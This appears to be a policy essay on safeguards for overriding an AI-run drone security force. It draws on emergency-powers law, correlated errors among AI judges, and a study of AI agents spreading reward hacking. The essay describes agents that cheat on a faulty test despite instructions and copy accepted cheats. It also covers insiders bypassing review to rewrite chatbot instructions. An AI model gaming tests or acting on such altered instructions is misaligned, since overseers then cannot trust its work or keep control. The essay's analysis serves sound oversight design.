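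The rule also exempts systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats the requirement as disproportionate. A police force that identified protesters in the square could therefore be exempt, even though a mistaken match could lead to a wrongful arrest.

The rule was due to start on 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect six days earlier, according to the National Law Review, moved the start for this group of systems to 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that biometric systems are among those postponed. There is no record yet of how the two-person check works in practice.

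### Changes that never reach the approvers

An insider may not need to deceive the approvers if the system lets changes through without their approval. On 14 May 2025, somebody changed the standing instructions of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok then began telling users about "white genocide" in South Africa when they asked about baseball and video games. The company called the change unauthorised and admitted that someone had "circumvented" its existing review process, according to Newsday (2025). It promised new checks so that employees could not change the instructions without review.

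It did not explain who made the change or how the change got past the reviewers, as VentureBeat pointed out. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the software let one person skip the review or someone defeated a stronger control.

There had been a warning three months earlier, in February, when an employee told Grok to ignore sources claiming that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Fortune (2025) quotes an xAI co-founder as saying that the employee made the change without asking anyone at the company for confirmation. xAI's internal process missed the change, but users found it because xAI let them read Grok's instructions, and the company then reversed it.

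Grok malfunctioned again in July 2025 after a change to code outside its instructions brought old instructions back into use for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). Nothing in the article suggests that anyone bypassed a review, but the incident shows that protecting the instructions is not enough if other parts of the software can alter their effect.

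The security force has the same weakness. A plotter who can't get three approvals for an abusive order might rewrite the AI systems' instructions so that the systems no longer refuse it. The order would then need no override, so the approvers would never hear of it. Changes to the AI systems' instructions, the drones' software and the list of keys should therefore need at least as many approvals as an override. The drones and servers should reject unsigned changes automatically, so that enforcement doesn't depend on employees following a policy. These changes are rarely urgent, so the approvers can take days to review them.

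### What approval costs in time

The best data on how quickly different groups respond in an emergency come from blockchain systems. Elem and Talmon compare three arrangements. In the most concentrated, a fixed set of people hold the keys that can freeze accounts or stop the system. In another, a council has a limited emergency mandate. In the broadest, the whole community votes. They propose a formula for choosing between them:

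ExpectedCost(m) = CentralizationCost(m) + Σ Pr[h] × (Time(m) × DamageRate(h) + BlastRate(m))

Here m is the arrangement and h is a type of attack. CentralizationCost is the ongoing loss of users' trust from giving some people special power, even if they never use it. Pr[h] is the probability of the attack, Time is how long the arrangement takes to stop it, and DamageRate is the loss per minute until then. BlastRate, despite its name, is a one-time harm to bystanders, such as customers who can't reach their money during a freeze. The Σ adds up the results for all types of attack.

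Suppose there is only one type of attack, which has a 10% chance of happening in a year and drains $1 million a minute. If key-holders stop it in 30 minutes, the loss is $30 million, or an average of $3 million a year. If a council takes 75 minutes, the average loss is $7.5 million a year. If both would disrupt bystanders equally, the council is the better choice only if its standing cost is at least $4.5 million a year lower.

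The formula makes the trade-off clear, but Elem and Talmon accept that designers can't estimate some of its terms confidently. For a security force, the standing cost would have to include the chance of a coup, which would be close to a guess. The formula also assumes that damage grows steadily over time, but some blockchain attacks finish within a single transaction and a drone strike takes seconds, so even 30 minutes can be far too slow.

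Elem and Talmon assembled 52 cases in which they could verify the timing, the people who decided and the outcome:

| Who decided | Cases | Typical time to contain the attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key-holders | 38 | about 30 minutes | 38.0% |
| Councils | 9 | 60–90 minutes | 54.4% |
| Full votes | 5 | days to weeks | 87.8% |

The times for key-holders and councils are medians. The table is not enough to conclude that slower and broader decisions work better. The 87.8% is the average of five scores (100, 73, 100, 66 and 100), so one failed vote in place of a perfect score would have cut it to 67.8%.

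The groups also faced different tasks. Key-holders usually acted while thieves were still taking money. Most of the votes came later, to recover money or repair the system, and in some cases someone else had already stopped the thieves. After the theft from the exchange Cetus in May 2025, for example, the operators of the Sui network first froze $162 million, and then 90.9% of the voting stake approved a plan to return it. That vote can't be fairly compared with a key-holder's first response. Elem and Talmon caution that what the votes achieved is closer to recovery than to containment.

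The researchers also picked the best-documented of 130 interventions rather than a random sample, and well-documented cases may have gone unusually well or badly.

The table also doesn't show how much time the second and third signatures add under a k-of-n rule, because its key-holder group mixes systems in which one person can act alone with systems that need several signatures. The 30-minute median suggests that a small group with keys at hand can respond fairly quickly, but most of the delay could come from working out what is happening.

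Some blockchain projects use different thresholds for different actions. Liqwid, a lending service, let its core team halt markets with one signature, within 5 to 15 minutes, if its price data failed, but a separate group needed four signatures to order a pause. StakeWise, which was affected by the Balancer theft, gave emergency powers to seven parties, only one of which was its core team. They recovered $20.7 million by cancelling tokens in the thief's wallet and issuing replacements, and StakeWise then called a vote on giving up the power.

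A security force could likewise let one approver ground the drones but require three to send them into a crowd. Elem and Talmon also found that narrow interventions, such as freezing particular accounts, contained attacks at least as well as broad ones. That is weak evidence from a different field, but it somewhat supports Forethought's idea of requiring several approvers for orders to large groups of weapons.

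Approvers may hesitate even when they are reachable. In presenting their work, Elem and Talmon point out that acting leaves a signature on the record, while doing nothing is easier to deny and can be safer for a career. An approver who doubts a request might not answer the phone. The log should therefore record when each approver received the request, and approvers should have to explain a failure to answer just as they explain an approval.

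### AI systems as approvers

AI approvers may share errors, just like the AI systems that check ordinary orders. Their advantage is that they can answer within seconds at any hour. If three of the five approvers were AI systems, the override holder would almost never have to wait for a person.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) to pick the better of two answers in 400 pairs. Each model was right 91–93% of the time. But their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent judges:

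n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Three judges with ρ = 0.56 are equivalent to 3/2.12, or about 1.4, independent ones. Five such judges would be equivalent to about 1.5, and adding more would never bring the total above 1/0.56, or about 1.8.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found much the same with nine somewhat older models from seven families. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The panel was equivalent to 2.2 independent judges, compared with 5.8 for human annotators. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. If the 1,000 items had been abusive orders, even a rule requiring all nine models to approve would have let through about 1 in 20.

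Sentences are a poor substitute for orders, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of the errors may be differences of opinion. Legal questions are more like the ones an approver would face. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

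More encouragingly, at least one of the 15 models in the Colombian study was right on 98.4% of the questions. If any one AI system can block an order, a single correct system could stop an unlawful order that a majority would approve. This supports requiring unanimity among the systems that check ordinary orders, though requiring it of 15 systems would block so many lawful orders that people would use the override constantly.

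Buying from different companies is only a partial remedy. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, leading models from different companies shared about as many errors as models from the same one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* mentions a Google model and one from the company Writer that gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two. Anyone choosing AI approvers should therefore measure their shared errors on realistic orders rather than rely on the suppliers' names.

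Mixing different kinds of model helps more. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.07 between the leading models and smaller, openly available ones. Adding five small models to six leading ones made the panel equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. However, the small models were much less accurate, and the mixed panel of eleven did slightly worse by majority vote (91.5%) than the three leading models from different companies (93.3%).

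AI approvers could also learn bad habits from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test that no honest solution could pass. Vaid instructed the agents not to cheat and to report problems they could not solve. When working alone, 7% of the agents cheated, compared with 94% when a shared record showed that a teammate had cheated and the system had accepted the work.

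Rejecting cheats did not stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer turned down 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Warnings from honest teammates worked well if they came early. In teams with one cheater, a single warning cut the number of agents who cheated from 61 of 80 to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2. But once the system had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

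These were coding tasks, most of the experiments used one model, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The reviewer's record is also encouraging, because the reviewer was the same model as the agents that readily cheated. A model may be much better at spotting a violation when its only job is to check.

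If the security force's AI approvers can read the archive of past overrides, they could treat one abusive order that was approved as a precedent for the next. Marking the order as a mistake may not be enough. In Vaid's experiments, a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced cheating only from 96% to 68%. Hiding past decisions and other approvers' votes from the AI approvers would be safer, although Vaid did not test this.

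AI approvers also pose a more basic problem. The override exists mainly for cases in which AI systems have wrongly refused a lawful order, and another AI system is likely to make the same mistake and refuse the override too. If three of the five approvers were AI systems that made this mistake, the two people could not reach the threshold, however obvious the emergency was to them. People should therefore hold enough of the places to approve an override without any AI system's consent. Under a 3-of-5 rule, that means at least three people, or four if the force wants to be able to act when one of them is unavailable.

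## Ratification by a legislature or a court

Named approvers can answer within minutes, but they work in private, and the override holder may know all of them. A legislature can debate an override in public, and a court can hear the people affected, but both usually take longer. Ratification therefore lets an override begin at once and lets an outside body decide whether it may continue.

Much depends on the default if the legislature or court makes no decision. The override can lapse, as under a sunset clause, or continue until that body stops it.

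### What silence does

Suppose an official takes direct control of the security force for 30 days, and parliament can vote before the period ends. A majority has a 30% chance of approving and a 30% chance of objecting. The other 40% of the time, parliament makes no decision because the parties are deadlocked or the speaker never schedules a vote. The override then has a 30% chance of surviving if it lapses without a decision, and a 70% chance if it continues without one. With the same odds at every later expiry, the formula for renewable powers gives an average duration of 43 days under the first rule and 100 days under the second.

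The default also affects whether a plotter gains by stopping parliament from meeting. If an override continues until a majority votes to end it, the plotter can prolong it by locking the doors or arresting members on their way in. If it lapses without approval, the plotter needs a majority to turn up and vote for it.

Coercing a legislature into granting emergency powers is hard, but it has happened. In March 1933 the German parliament voted 444 to 94 for the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament. Storm troopers stood in the building, and the Communist members were in custody or in hiding. Counting absent members as votes against would not have blocked the act, because 444 was more than two-thirds of all 647 seats.

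Lapse by default can also end an override that people still need. A real attack might prevent parliament from meeting, and the security force would then lose its override during the attack. Members could vote remotely, or the law could let a standing committee or a court grant one short extension. The override holder must not be able to choose that body, or the holder would have a reason to keep parliament from meeting. An emergency stop needs the opposite default. It should stay in force without a vote, so that grounded drones don't take off again because parliament is in recess.

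### The National Emergencies Act

In the early 1970s, the US Senate set up a committee to study how to end the only national emergency it knew to be in force, which President Truman had declared in 1950. The committee found four in force, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025). It also found more than 470 emergency powers that Congress had given presidents, according to The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting*. Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 to bring these powers under control.

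Under the Act, an emergency ends on its anniversary unless the president notifies Congress that it will continue. The override holder can therefore renew the power alone, despite what looks like a sunset clause. The oldest emergency on the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) blocks Iranian government property. President Carter declared it in November 1979, and presidents were still renewing it in November 2025. Another emergency, over Iranian oil, technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because one renewal came early and the next came late, but the president continued it anyway.

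The Act originally let Congress end an emergency by a concurrent resolution, which needs a simple majority in both chambers and does not go to the president for signature. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* that Congress cannot change people's legal position by votes that bypass the president. Congress therefore amended the Act in 1985 to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

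Senator Charles Mathias, who sponsored the amendment, thought it would make little practical difference because a disagreement between Congress and the president would lead to the same impasse with either kind of resolution. He was probably too optimistic. If every member votes, ending an emergency against the president's wishes takes 290 representatives and 67 senators, so the president can keep it with the support of 34 senators. If emergencies lapsed without approval, the president would need a majority in both chambers to keep one.

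The Act also requires each chamber to "meet to consider a vote" on every emergency every six months, but attaches no consequence to skipping the review. A Senate committee reviewed the Iranian emergency twice in 1980. The Congressional Research Service found no public record of Congress discussing whether to end an emergency between then and 2005.

By February 2025, members of Congress had introduced 16 resolutions to end emergencies, and only one had become law. It ended the Covid-19 emergency in April 2023, a month before President Biden had planned to end it. In 2019 both chambers voted twice to end the emergency that President Trump had declared at the southern border, and he vetoed both resolutions. The House tried to override the first veto, but the vote of 248 to 181 was 38 votes short of the required two-thirds.

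About 50 emergencies are in force today. The Preamble counts 48, and other counts range from 43 to 51. The counts differ partly because the records are unclear. The Brennan Center's list, for example, includes two emergencies, from 1980 and 2020, that no president seems to have continued or ended.

### The votes of 2025 and 2026

Trump's tariffs led to an unusual number of attempts to end emergencies. *Update on Tariffs* (2025), by the trade association ASA, gives the results of the three Senate votes in October 2025. Roll Call's *Senate rejects resolution to stop tariffs in tie vote* (2025) reports an earlier resolution that failed in a tie, and CFR's *The House Votes to Rein in Trump's Canada Tariffs* covers the other two votes.

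| Date | Chamber | Tariffs based on the emergency | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Senate | Canada | Passed, 51–48 |
| April 2025 | Senate | Most countries | Failed on a tie |
| October 2025 | Senate | Brazil | Passed, 52–48 |
| October 2025 | Senate | Canada | Passed, 50–46 |
| October 2025 | Senate | Most countries | Passed, 51–47 |
| February 2026 | House | Canada | Passed, 219–211 |

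None of these votes ended an emergency. Both chambers voted to end the one behind the Canadian tariffs, but they passed separate resolutions, so neither reached the president. The House resolution went to the Senate Finance Committee on 12 February 2026, and Congress Docket's *Relating to a national emergency by the President on February 1, 2025* (2025) shows no later action. The Supreme Court struck down the tariffs on 20 February.

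House leaders had prevented a vote for most of the previous year. The Act lets members force a resolution out of committee after 15 calendar days. In March 2025 the House resolved not to count the remaining days of its session as calendar days for this purpose, so the 15 days never passed. An attacker who stops a drone's clock similarly keeps a credential from expiring. The block lasted until February 2026, when three Republicans joined the Democrats in refusing to extend it.

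The president would almost certainly have vetoed the resolution if both chambers had passed it, and its 219 votes out of 430 in the House were 68 short of the two-thirds needed to override. The prospect of a veto also seems to have reduced support for the resolution. According to CFR, many House Republicans privately opposed the tariffs but voted to keep the emergency, since defying the president would have risked their careers for nothing. The month before, the House had failed to override his vetoes of two other bills, although both had originally passed by more than two-thirds.

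Several proposals would reverse the default, so that an emergency ends unless Congress approves it. A bill published by govinfo would require Congress to pass a law approving the emergency within 20 session days. Session days are days on which a chamber meets, so 20 of them can take well over a month. Representative Roy's *Article One Act* (2026) would also require a law for each renewal.

Diamond (2026), in *One Emergency After Another*, expects Trump to veto any bill that narrows his emergency powers. Congress would then need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to change the present default. Whoever designs the security force should settle the default before anyone holds the override.

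### The 60-day limit and the war with Iran

The War Powers Resolution of 1973 sets a much stricter rule. A president who sends forces into hostilities without authorisation must report to Congress within 48 hours. The report starts a 60-day clock, after which the forces must withdraw unless Congress has authorised the operation. On paper, the operation lapses by default, so Congress does not have to vote to end it and the president cannot prolong it with a veto.

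The war with Iran began on 28 February 2026, and Congress had not authorised it by the deadline of 1 May. That day Trump wrote to congressional leaders that the hostilities "have terminated", because US and Iranian forces had not exchanged fire since he ordered a ceasefire on 7 April.

Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution* (2026) argues that this was wrong. The US Navy was still blockading Iran's ports, and on the day of the letter Trump told an audience, "We're in a war." On 19 April, a destroyer had fired on an Iranian vessel, which marines then seized. On 4 May, US forces destroyed six Iranian speedboats and shot down drones and missiles.

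The dispute is over the meaning of "hostilities", which the law does not define. A House committee wrote in its report at the time that the word also covered confrontations in which nobody had yet fired, but Congress left that explanation out of the law. Since 1975 the executive branch has preferred to limit the word to an active exchange of fire. Even under that definition, the letter is hard to reconcile with the events of 19 April.

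Earlier presidents had also avoided the time limit. During clashes with Iran in 1987 and 1988, the Reagan administration reported each exchange of fire as a separate incident, which restarted the count each time. In 2011 the Obama administration claimed that its air strikes in Libya no longer amounted to hostilities, partly because they put few Americans at risk.

The Trump administration took this argument further in November 2025 to defend its strikes on boats that it accused of carrying drugs. An official told the Washington Post that the law was about putting American service members in danger, whereas these strikes came largely from unmanned aircraft. If that reading prevailed, a force made up entirely of drones might be able to kill any number of people without triggering the law's time limit.

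Nobody enforced the deadline, and PBS's *Trump says deadline for Congress to approve Iran war doesn't apply* (2026) reported that Congress did not try. In June the House passed a resolution to end the war, and the Senate then passed it by 50 votes to 48. Zengerle (2026), in *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war*, reported that it was the first time both chambers had directed a president to withdraw forces under the 1973 law. They had passed a similar resolution on Yemen in 2019, but that one needed the president's signature, and Trump vetoed it.

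ABC News' *Congress passes war powers resolution, offering rare rebuke of Trump* (2026) reports that the White House dismissed the June vote as having "no significance". Fighting escalated in July. Scripps News' *Senate rejects war powers resolution aimed at rebuking Trump over Iran war* (2026) reports that the Senate rejected another House-approved measure on 24 September and that the war was still going on.

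The default failed here because the president decided whether the time limit was running. If each drone counts its own hours under an override, no official can stop the count by renaming the operation, and parliament doesn't need a majority to enforce the deadline.

### South Korea, 3 December 2024

At about 10:27 p.m. on 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law on live television. He accused the opposition, which had a majority in the National Assembly, of paralysing the government, and claimed he had to protect the country from forces sympathetic to North Korea. A military decree then banned all political activity, including the Assembly's, and put the media under military control.

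Article 77 of South Korea's constitution allows martial law in a war or a comparable emergency. The president must notify the National Assembly without delay, and must lift martial law if a majority of all members (151 of 300) demands it. Martial law therefore continues unless the Assembly votes to end it, but the president cannot veto that vote.

Police closed the gates of the Assembly, and some members, including the Speaker, climbed over the fence. Special forces arrived by helicopter, broke windows and entered the main building. Staff blocked the doors with furniture and sprayed the soldiers with fire extinguishers, while crowds outside obstructed the troops' vehicles. The Constitutional Court later found that Yoon had told the special forces commander to break down the doors and drag the members out because too few were inside yet for a vote, but the soldiers did not do so.

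At about 1 a.m., the 190 members who had reached the chamber, including 18 from Yoon's party, voted unanimously to end martial law. Soldiers began to leave soon after, but Yoon did not announce that he would lift martial law until about 4:30 a.m., six hours after he had declared it.

The Constitutional Court unanimously removed Yoon from office on 4 April 2025. His side had argued that martial law was short and did little damage. The court replied that the Assembly had been able to vote quickly because citizens resisted and soldiers and police carried out their orders passively, so Yoon could take no credit for the outcome.

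### How much the rule did

The rule worked that night only because the soldiers held back. The Assembly had 39 votes more than it needed, so the soldiers could have prevented the decision by keeping out or removing another 40 members. That would not have been difficult for armed special forces facing office staff with fire extinguishers.

South Korea's 1972 constitution required the president to lift martial law at the National Assembly's request. In May 1980, as the Assembly was about to meet to consider such a request, troops under General Chun Doo-hwan sealed off the building. The Assembly did not vote, and martial law lasted until January 1981.

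The rule still mattered in 2024 because it gave members a reason to go to the building and a number of votes to reach. The vote then gave soldiers who already doubted their orders a clear legal reason to leave. But we can't tell from the two cases how much each factor contributed, because by 2024 South Korea had also been a democracy for more than three decades and its officers had seen Chun go to prison for what he did.

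Drones under an override would not hold back, so if they had guarded the gates that night, most of the 190 members would probably never have reached the chamber. The override should therefore never extend to parliament, its members or the courts. South Korea made a similar limit law in July 2025, when it amended the Martial Law Act to bar soldiers and police from entering the Assembly without the Speaker's permission and to forbid anyone from obstructing its members. Designers could build the limit into the drones' software.

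Making overrides lapse by default would add a second barrier. After 24 hours, for example, the drones could refuse further override orders without a new signature from parliament. With the threshold signatures described earlier, at least 151 of the 300 members would have to sign on their own devices. They could do so from home, so closing the building would not stop them. Plotters could still threaten members or steal their devices, but they would have to do that to 151 people. Members should also be able to end the override at any time, because plotters could arrest many opponents in 24 hours.

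### Evidence from many countries

Many other countries have rules like South Korea's. In *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, Bjørnskov and Voigt coded the emergency rules in 351 past and present constitutions. About 90% of countries now have emergency rules in their constitutions. Among constitutions with these rules, the share requiring someone other than the person declaring the emergency to approve it rose from 44% in 1950 to 56% in 2017. The approver is most often one chamber of the legislature (39%) or both (19%). In 14% of cases it is the government or cabinet, which provides little outside check on a head of state.

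The share of constitutions that set a fixed period for emergencies and require the legislature to approve an extension also rose, from just under 19% in 1979 to 35.9% in 2017. Only 15% of emergency constitutions explicitly prevent the government from dissolving the legislature during an emergency. Without that protection, there may be no legislature to vote on ratification.

These figures describe legal texts, which are a poor guide to how governments behave. Bjørnskov and Voigt combined the main features into an index of emergency powers from 0 to 1, with higher scores for weaker limits. Democracies and autocracies both average 0.31. One possible explanation is that autocrats ignore limits that democratic governments have to respect.

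Bjørnskov and Voigt have also compared how countries fared in natural disasters. Human rights suffered more in countries whose constitutions made it easier to declare an emergency. More people died where the constitution gave the executive more power, even after Bjørnskov and Voigt accounted for the severity of the disaster. The finding about deaths is some evidence against the view that limiting emergency powers leads to more deaths. But countries with different constitutions differ in many other ways, and this kind of comparison can't rule out that those differences caused the deaths.

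The Covid-19 pandemic was a more direct test, because nearly every government declared an emergency at about the same time. The legal scholar Chrystie Swiney reviewed the orders of almost 60 democracies in *Will governments use pandemic emergency orders to expand their powers indefinitely?* (Good Authority, 2020). More than 90% of the orders had expiry dates, mostly 15 days to three months away. Nearly all the governments had extended their orders by June 2020, though the pandemic was only a few months old then and many extensions were reasonable.

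Spain shows how votes on extensions can restrain a government even when it wins them. Its constitution limits a state of alarm to 15 days unless the lower house approves an extension. The first extension passed in March 2020 with 321 votes in favour and none against, but one in June passed by only 177 votes to 155. Between those votes, the government asked for an extension of about a month and settled for 15 days. That autumn, however, parliament approved a single extension of six months. Spain's Constitutional Court later struck it down, partly because parliament had given up its regular control over the emergency.

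In *The Bound Executive* (2021), Ginsburg and Versteeg surveyed legal responses to the COVID-19 pandemic around the world and found that in most countries, legislatures, courts or regional governments placed real limits on the executive. This contradicts a common view that such checks collapse in a crisis. However, the survey recorded only whether these bodies took part in decisions or ruled against the government. It did not measure whether people were better off as a result, which is harder to observe. The finding also may not apply to an attempted coup, because a pandemic develops over weeks and gives no one a reason to arrest the opposition.

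A stricter form of ratification raises the required majority over time, which the constitutional scholar Bruce Ackerman calls a "supermajoritarian escalator". He proposes that a simple majority can approve the first extension, but later ones need 60%, then 70%, then 80%. At the 80% stage, 61 members of a 300-seat parliament could end the emergency by withholding their votes. This would offset the advantage that powers seem to gain in opinion experiments from already being in place. It would also let a small party demand favours during a long war, which may be why few countries have tried anything like it.

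### Courts and emergency surveillance

A judge can decide faster than a parliament, but only if the law gives the judge conditions to check. Diamond points out that American courts often refuse to review whether a national emergency exists because they treat this as a political question. Some statutes let the president use a power whenever an emergency has been declared, which leaves a court with no standard to apply. Courts have reviewed emergency powers more effectively where a law sets conditions. For example, one federal judge blocked the use of National Guard troops in Oregon because the president's reasons were "untethered to facts".

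The security force's rules should therefore set conditions for a lawful override that a judge can test. A judge can test whether "a person has fired at officers within the past hour", whereas a condition such as "public order is at risk" leaves the decision almost entirely to the override holder's judgment.

American law already has a procedure in which an official acts first and a court decides later. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, the government normally needs an order from a special court before it wiretaps a suspected spy or terrorist in the United States. In an emergency, the steps are:

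1. The Attorney General decides that the surveillance cannot wait and that the facts would justify an order.
2. The Attorney General approves the surveillance and informs a judge of the court at the same time.
3. The government applies to the court as soon as practicable, and within seven days at most.
4. Without an order, the surveillance must stop when the government has the information it wanted, when the court refuses, or after seven days, whichever comes first.
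5. If the court refuses, the government generally cannot use the material as evidence. It also cannot use what it learned about Americans without their consent, except where the information points to a threat of death or serious injury.

The surveillance lapses by default if the court does not act. The Attorney General also has a reason to be careful, because a refused application means losing the material collected. However, the deadline has grown from 24 hours in the original law to 72 hours in 2001 and seven days in 2008.

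Ratification suits surveillance better than force, because the government can lock away a recording after a refusal to ratify, while no court can undo a shooting. For the security force, a refusal could free detainees, as an expiry would, and also bar prosecutors from using the drones' recordings.

### What a high approval rate means

The special court rejected 11 of more than 33,900 applications between 1979 and 2012, or about 1 in 3,100, according to Justice Department reports to Congress. Critics concluded that the court was a rubber stamp. It meets in secret and hears only the government's side for most applications.

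The court's defenders read the same figure as a sign of careful filtering. Government lawyers know the judges' standards, drop weak cases and revise others after questions from the court's staff. In 2013 the presiding judge, Reggie Walton, told senators that the court's questions or actions had led to substantive changes in 24.4% of applications over three months. The federal courts have since published fuller figures. In 2017 the court received 1,614 applications. It granted 1,147 unchanged, modified 391, denied 50 in part and denied 26 in full.

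These numbers make the crudest version of the rubber-stamp charge hard to defend, because a court that changes a quarter of applications is evidently reading them. But they don't show how many bad applications get through. The refusal rate is the share of applications that are bad multiplied by the share of those that the court catches. A rate of 0.03% could mean that 0.03% of applications were bad and the court caught them all, or equally that 3% were bad and it caught one in a hundred.

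Only a check of approved applications can separate the two, and one such check had worrying results. The court approved four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's 2016 campaign. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in them, including facts in Page's favour that the FBI had left out. The judges could not have found most of these by reading the applications more carefully. The case shows how a court can fail when the applicant controls which facts it sees, though one famous case can't give an error rate.

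A court that reviews the security force's overrides would have the same problem if it heard only from the override holder. It could also hear a useful opposing view, because at least one AI system has refused every order that needs an override. The court should automatically get the same raw material as the approvers, including that system's reasons for refusing, so that the override holder can't leave anything out. A lawyer should also argue for the people whom the override affects.

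### Two urgent routes in the EU's AI Act

European law has begun to apply the same idea to AI. Article 5 of the AI Act largely bans the police from using live face-matching cameras and other remote biometric identification in public places. It allows exceptions for purposes such as finding a kidnapped person or preventing an imminent terrorist attack, if national law also permits them. Each use needs prior authorisation from a court or an independent administrative authority whose decision is binding.

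The override in paragraph 3 lets the police start without authorisation in a justified case of urgency, as long as they request it without undue delay and within 24 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop immediately and delete all the data and results.

The 24-hour limit applies only to the request. Article 5 sets no deadline for the authority's answer, so the camera search may continue while an overworked court considers the case, unless national law prevents this. The American surveillance rule is stricter on this point, although it allows more time for the application. A simple fix would be to end the use automatically if no authorisation arrives within, for example, 48 hours of the start.

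Deletion also doesn't erase what officers have already learned. If the cameras lead the police to a protester's home before the court refuses approval, officers will still know the address after they delete the match. The Act does forbid decisions that harm someone legally if they are based solely on the system's output. Annual reports must state how many requests the authorities received and how they decided them, so researchers should eventually be able to compare approval rates between European countries, though they will need to interpret them as cautiously as the American rates.

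For exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life, Article 46 lets a national regulator allow an organisation to use a high-risk AI system for a limited time while the checks the Act requires are still under way. In an urgent case, police or civil protection authorities can start using the system before the regulator has agreed. They must request authorisation during or after the use without undue delay, a vaguer deadline than 24 hours. If the regulator refuses, they must stop at once and discard the results.

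When a regulator grants an authorisation under the ordinary route, it must inform the European Commission and the other member states. If none of them objects within 15 calendar days, the Act treats the authorisation as justified. Accepting an untested system by default may be tolerable for software that predicts floods, but it would be a poor rule for armed drones. There is no experience with this route yet, since the duties it waives do not begin until December 2027.

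## Review after the event

The errors in the Carter Page applications were found only because an inspector general reviewed the files after the court had approved the applications. People who review an override afterward likewise have more time and evidence than an approver or a judge had during the emergency. Review after the event adds no delay, but it can't undo what the security force has done. Most of its value therefore depends on whether people behave better because they expect it.

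### What a review needs

A review of the security force's overrides would need:

- A complete list of uses, which should come from the tamper-evident log and the drones' own records, not from the override holder.
- A reviewer whom the override holder can't dismiss, and who can demand documents and question witnesses.
- A standard for judging each use, as specific as the conditions that a judge would test.
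- A deadline, so that the findings arrive while witnesses still remember the events.
- A consequence for abuse, such as losing the override or facing a prosecutor.

Leaving out one part of the review can make the other parts useless. Australia's health agency had its own list of every emergency access, but many clinics never read their logs, and those that ignored the agency's letters seem to have faced no penalty.

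### When the prospect of review deters

Let q be the chance that the reviewer examines a particular override, d the chance that she recognises an abuse when she examines one, L the penalty and G the gain from the abuse. Someone who weighs these coolly will hold back if

q × d × L > G

The reviewer in an earlier example had time to investigate 50 of 501 overrides, so q was about 0.1. If she recognises half of the abuses she investigates, d is 0.5 and q × d is about 0.05, so the penalty has to be more than 20 times the gain. If the force had only 30 overrides and she investigated them all, a penalty a little more than twice the gain would be enough.

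In this formula, doubling the chance of getting caught has the same effect as doubling the penalty, but people may respond more to the chance. *Deterrence approach on the compliance with electronic medical records privacy policy* (Kuo, Talley and Cheng, 2019) cites a meta-analysis that found this for white-collar offences such as fraud. The paper's own survey of 303 staff at a Taiwanese hospital linked both the certainty and the severity of punishment to a stronger intention to follow privacy rules. The survey measured only what people said they would do.

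A reviewer who can't examine everything can pick cases at random. If a fraction f of the cases is abusive, each pick misses the abusive ones with probability 1 − f. The chance that m picks include at least one abuse is therefore

1 − (1 − f)^m

If 5% of cases are abusive, a reviewer needs to check 59 random cases to have a 95% chance of including an abuse. If 1% are abusive, she needs 299. These numbers assume that she recognises every abuse she sees. If she recognises only half and 5% of cases are abusive, she needs 119 cases for a 95% chance of catching one.

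Random sampling works well for detecting habitual abuse, but it can easily miss a single grave act. If one of 501 overrides were abusive, an auditor would have to examine 476 of them to have a 95% chance of including it. She should therefore examine every override and save random sampling for the far more numerous orders that the AI systems approved. Some of those may be abusive too, because the systems can all miss the same problem.

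### A warning on the same night

Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022), in *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access*, tested email warnings as a very cheap form of review. Monitoring software at a large academic medical centre flagged staff who opened the records of patients they were not treating. Between January and July 2018, it caught 444 staff viewing records without permission. The centre emailed 219 of them the same night to say that they had opened a record without a known work-related purpose and that this was a privacy violation. The other 225 received no email.

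Only 4 of the 219 people who got the email (2%) committed another violation during the trial, compared with 90 of the other 225 (40%). Those 90 people committed 326 further violations. The centre disciplined nobody until the trial was over, so the email probably worked by showing people that someone was watching, which raised their own estimate of q × d.

This result calls for caution. Jiang and colleagues label the trial "nonrandomized" but also write that they selected the recipients at random, without explaining the contradiction. Their description of the statistics mentions a comparison of Medicaid costs at different types of hospital, which is unrelated to the trial and may be left over from another paper. Culbertson also led Protenus, a company that sells software for detecting this kind of snooping, so he had a commercial interest in a good result. Even so, a gap between 2% and 40%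 is too large to be due to chance.

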